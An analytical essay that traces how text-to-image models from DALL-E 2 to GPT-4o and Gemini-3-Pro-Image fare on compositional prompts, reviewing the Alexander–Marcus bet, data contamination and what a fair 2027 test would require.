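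Hu and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite each prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 drew it. The strict score rose from 15% to 33%. Prompts that required a calculation gained most, going from 7% to 56%, while those that required spatial reasoning, such as perspective and three-dimensional layout, did not improve. So in many of these failures, the image model could draw the scene once the prompt spelled out what it should contain.

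### The failures then and now

In the table, "solved" means the best current models rarely fail at simple requests of that kind, "reduced" means they succeed much more often than DALL-E 2 did but not reliably, and "persistent" means failure is still common.

| Kind of failure | Finding in 2022 | Best later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | DALL-E 2 mixed up the colours of two cubes | Gemini-3-Pro-Image met 91–98% of conditions on single objects (Abraham and colleagues) | Solved in simple scenes |
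| Relations | People accepted 22% of images (Conwell and Ullman) | GPT-Image-2 drew a still life with eight relations (Hu and colleagues), but both leading models failed most prompts where a property depended on a relation | Reduced |
| Number | One image in ten had seven pieces of pear | Gemini-3-Pro-Image was reliable up to nine objects; GPT-Image-2 failed at 37 | Reduced; persistent for large numbers |
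| Negation | Umbrellas appeared when the prompt excluded them | Newer open-weight models averaged 42% on one negated statement (Elfatairy and colleagues); Gemini-3-Pro-Image did far better on simple shapes | Reduced in the best closed model; persistent in open-weight ones |
| Object parts | One of 17 prompts partly right | 13 of 17 right within three tries in July 2025 (Davis) | Reduced |
| Written text | Usually misspelled | Short text is usually legible; the best score on the hardest text prompts was 42% | Solved for short text; persistent for exacting requests |
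| Common sense | No giant coin, and no parents older than the old man | Gears and mirrors right, but at most 14% on the hardest physical prompts | Reduced; persistent on hard prompts |
| Many conditions at once | Ball, pyramid, car and toaster: none of ten right | Gemini-3-Pro-Image met six conditions together in 20% of images | Persistent |

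## Was this a limit of the method, and how can such a claim be judged?

The image models that followed DALL-E 2 were generally bigger, but their developers also changed the training data and how the models processed prompts and generated images. If a larger copy of DALL-E 2 would have fixed the errors, its method was sound and the model was too small. If fixing them required a new design, the critics were right about the old design, though not necessarily about neural networks in general.

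### From CLIP to models that reason

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's Imagen, which replaced CLIP with T5-XXL, a large language model trained only on text. Imagen's image generator could also use a separate embedding for each piece of the prompt, whereas DALL-E 2's decoder got most of its information from a single embedding. The separate embeddings worked much better than pooling them into one.

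Raters compared images from two generators of the same size, one trained with the T5-XXL text encoder and the other with CLIP. The prompts came from DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult prompts in eleven categories. Raters found that the T5-XXL images matched the prompts better in every category. On ordinary photograph captions, the two encoders had about equal automatic scores, so CLIP's weakness mattered mainly for harder descriptions.

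T5-XXL differs from CLIP's text encoder in both size and training, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. But larger versions of T5 also beat smaller ones, which is an effect of size. Enlarging the text encoder also helped much more than enlarging the image generator.

OpenAI improved the training captions for DALL-E 3. Captions on the web often leave out the position, number and colour of objects, so a model has little chance to learn how words for these relate to pictures. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues built a model that wrote long descriptions of the training images. These synthetic captions made up 95% of those used to train DALL-E 3.

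"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions" reports a controlled experiment in which identical image models were trained on the same pictures with different captions. The models trained on synthetic captions followed descriptions better, especially long descriptions. However, the experiment used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its text, and CLIP is poor at telling which property belongs to which object, so the results are better evidence about following prompts in general than about compositionality.

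Betker and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 expand short prompts before DALL-E 3 drew them. One example was the 2022 note's prompt about paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter. GPT-4's version described a person "holding a gigantic quarter the size of a pizza", which left less for the image model to infer. Expanding the DrawBench prompts raised DALL-E 3's score from 70% to 81%, but DALL-E 2's only from 49% to 52%, so clearer descriptions alone would not have fixed the older model's failures.

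Words such as "behind" and "underneath" remained unreliable. Betker and colleagues blamed their captioning model, which was itself bad at stating positions. Their examples of common failures included a horse riding an astronaut. Alexander had predicted a model that was simply a bigger DALL-E 2. OpenAI did scale up the model for DALL-E 3, but it also changed the captions and made many other improvements that it neither described nor tested separately.

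The clearest design change came with GPT-4o. DALL-E 2, Imagen and DALL-E 3 were all diffusion models, which work on the whole picture at once. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, each depending on the earlier ones. It is also part of the model that handles language. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), the company trained it on images and text together, and it could handle 10 to 20 objects where other systems struggled with five to eight.

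OpenAI published no experiment showing which change mattered. Gabriel Goh, who led the work on image generation, speculated to The Verge that drawing in sequence might explain the better binding. But Google's Parti also drew in sequence, and in 2022 it passed only two of the bet's prompts by Alexander's count, so that was not enough by itself. One guess, published in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, is that GPT-4o drafts the image in sequence and then passes the draft to a diffusion model.

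Some newer models also reason before they draw. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning, web search and other tools, but does not explain the model's architecture. OpenAI promises better handling of complex instructions in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), again without explaining the method. Google built Gemini-3-Pro-Image on its language model Gemini 3 Pro, according to Fortin and Raisinghani's *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model*.

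Gemini-3-Pro-Image gives users only a summary of its reasoning. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) asked it to add one apple to a table at each of 100 steps. Three times in a row, according to its summaries, the model counted seven apples and confirmed a new total of eight, but no new apple appeared. At the next step it added a whole row of apples. Each step started from the previous picture, and repeated editing degrades images, so the experiment is weak evidence about single prompts. Still, it shows that the reasoning can be right when the picture is wrong, and that the model can miss the error when it checks its own work.

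Scale clearly helped, but GPT-4o is not just a larger DALL-E 2. The 2022 failures were partly a limit of DALL-E 2's design and training data. They were not a limit of trained neural networks in general, since later models of that kind overcame many of them.

It is harder to tell how much the newest systems' success depends on tools outside the network. In 2022, Marcus exempted language models "hybridized with symbolic systems" (programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules). If an image model wrote and ran code to lay out a scene, its success might not count against his claim.

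### What Alexander and Marcus disagree about

Alexander sees no fundamental difference between matching patterns and understanding. In his view, AI systems move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and we call the result understanding once the patterns are as deep as those humans can match. He thinks humans still have much more of a certain kind of mental agency, but he considers that a difference of degree.

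His evidence in 2022 was the reruns on Astral Codex Ten, in which a newer GPT-3 passed most of the prompts that earlier language models had failed. For example, GPT-2 had completed a sentence about growing up in Mykonos with the speaker being fluent in Creole, while the newer GPT-3 completed it with Greek. He did not claim that this proved Marcus wrong, and pointed out that an improved version of ELIZA, a primitive chatbot from the 1960s, could fix a specific complaint and still have nothing like human intelligence.

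Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw "zero qualitative change". He cared whether the same general kinds of failure kept appearing, not whether a model still failed on a specific string of words. He offered to bet that if he and Davis had unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

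Alexander declined because he expected them to find many too. He and Marcus disagreed about what those failures would mean. Alexander objected that Marcus could not name any kind of reasoning problem that GPT models would never solve. If each generation solved more problems than the last, he asked, why would progress stop before 100%? But steady progress can level off, and Alexander himself was close to 50-50 on whether scaling alone would produce a model of the world. He gave only a 40% chance that general AI would arrive without another paradigm shift.

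In 2025, Marcus objected that the bet's five prompts were open to data contamination, because developers can train a model on many examples similar to a known prompt. He then asked GPT-4o for a row of five figures on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor with a bicycle that has no wheels.

GPT-4o failed four times. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. These are errors in the number of parts, and Marcus did not report that any figure in that picture was in the wrong place or carrying the wrong thing. The prompt also has seven conditions, counting the order of the figures. A model that met each condition 80% of the time, independently, would have a 21% chance of getting the whole picture right and a 39% chance of failing four times in a row.

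GPT-4o had also made mistakes on Alexander's longer fox prompt, which described a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a specified headline. The prompt also included a raven on the fox's shoulder with a key in its mouth.

Alexander compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once. Similarly, he wrote, language models could multiply two-digit numbers without writing out the steps, but not three-digit ones. He admitted that he couldn't prove this explanation and that a model, unlike the person, has access to the whole prompt while it draws. He expected the problem to disappear once models could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue.

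If Alexander is right, short prompts should usually succeed even when the scene is unfamiliar, and long prompts should fail even when each part is easy. Some later results fit this. GPT-4o drew a rabbit with four ears on its first try, and Gemini-3-Pro-Image did much worse with six conditions than with one. But DALL-E 3 did worse when the researchers reversed short prompts, for example to a rabbit chasing a tiger, and prompt length can't explain that. Gemini-3-Pro-Image's mistakes with the apples also show that an added check is not enough if it is unreliable.

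### How each side can mislead itself

Davis noticed a flaw in Alexander's reruns of the language-model prompts. Alexander tested only examples that the older model had got wrong, so he could find improvements but not cases where a newer model failed at something the older one could do. Even a model that had not improved could look better on such a test. For example, a model that gets a random half of its answers right each time would get about half of its earlier failures right when asked again. Marcus reported that when Davis reran the full set of questions from their 2020 article on GPT-3, the improvement was far more modest and some answers had got worse.

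In 2022, Alexander checked for data contamination by trying a conceptually similar prompt alongside each language-model prompt. He concluded that OpenAI had not simply added Marcus's examples by hand. In 2025, he published no such variants of the bet's five image prompts.

Contamination was a real possibility for image models. Within a month of the 2022 note, Saharia and colleagues had put some of its prompts into DrawBench, along with a horse riding an astronaut. OpenAI later used DrawBench to evaluate DALL-E 3. Testing a model on a prompt gives developers a reason to care about that prompt, even if they don't train on it. Despite the publicity, DALL-E 3 still had trouble with the horse and astronaut more than a year later.

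Marcus argued that GPT-4o succeeded on prompts people had already discussed and did worse on new ones. But his stage prompt was also much more complicated than any prompt in the bet. When he tried a simpler prompt, for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, GPT-4o drew it correctly. A better check for contamination would keep the difficulty the same, for example by replacing the raven and key in the original prompt with a parrot and a spoon.

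Marcus's approach has another weakness. A critic who can keep choosing new prompts will eventually find a failure as long as the model still makes errors. If a model gets 95% of prompts right, a critic who tries sixty has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Marcus allowed that it might take three paragraphs to make GPT-4 fail instead of one, which would be a large improvement but would not have changed his conclusion.

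People make mistakes too, so an error does not by itself show that a system lacks understanding. Alexander gave a five-year-old the questions Marcus had given GPT-3, and the child got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child is a tiny sample, but the comparison gives some idea of what the model's score means.

### A fair test of the 2027 prediction

Marcus ended his 2025 reply by offering Alexander another bet. He had found half a dozen failures in less than an hour that he thought even a teenager would notice. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and blamed them on "limitations inherent in LLMs" (large language models). The table compares his prediction with what a fair test would need.

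| Requirement | Reason | Marcus's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A stated scope: one model, one architecture or all learned systems | Neither side can change the claim after seeing the result | Covers LLMs, but leaves open whether a system with other tools counts |
| Unseen prompts drawn by a fixed rule | Developers can't train on them, and critics can't search for failures | Doesn't say who chooses the prompts or how |
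| Per-image success rates | One success or failure says little about reliability | Says "easy to find" but gives no rate |
| A human baseline | People also make mistakes | Says a teenager would notice the errors, but not how well people would do the task |
| Judges named beforehand | Neither side can decide its own case | Names none |
| A date | The claim can't stay open forever | End of 2027 |

One of Alexander's 2022 forecasts meets more of these requirements. He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems. He suggested beating a ten-year-old as a possible standard. The forecast has a scope, a date and a human baseline, but no fixed set of questions and no judge.

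Taken literally, Marcus's prediction looks likely to come true. In 2026, even Gemini-3-Pro-Image failed most prompts that combined six conditions, and anyone can write such prompts quickly. But finding errors in 2027 would not show that they come from an inherent limit.

In a better bet, an independent person would write a rule for combining objects, properties and relations into scenes with one to six conditions. In December 2027, that person would use the rule to generate 100 new prompts. The best model then available would produce ten images for each prompt, and people would draw the same scenes with the prompt in front of them. Judges would record what each picture contained before seeing its prompt, much as Abraham and colleagues did. Both sides would agree in advance how far below the human success rate the model's must fall for Marcus to win.

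A single test would still show only how good models were on that date. To learn whether a limit is inherent, researchers would need to repeat the test as models improve. If later models of the same design as Gemini-3-Pro-Image could handle twelve conditions and then twenty-four, that would support Alexander's view that the limit is one of capacity. If they kept failing at around six despite more data and computing power, while people succeeded, Marcus would have good evidence of a limit in that design. To extend the claim to all learned systems, he would also need to explain why none could do better. A learned system that composed scenes as reliably as people would refute this broader claim.
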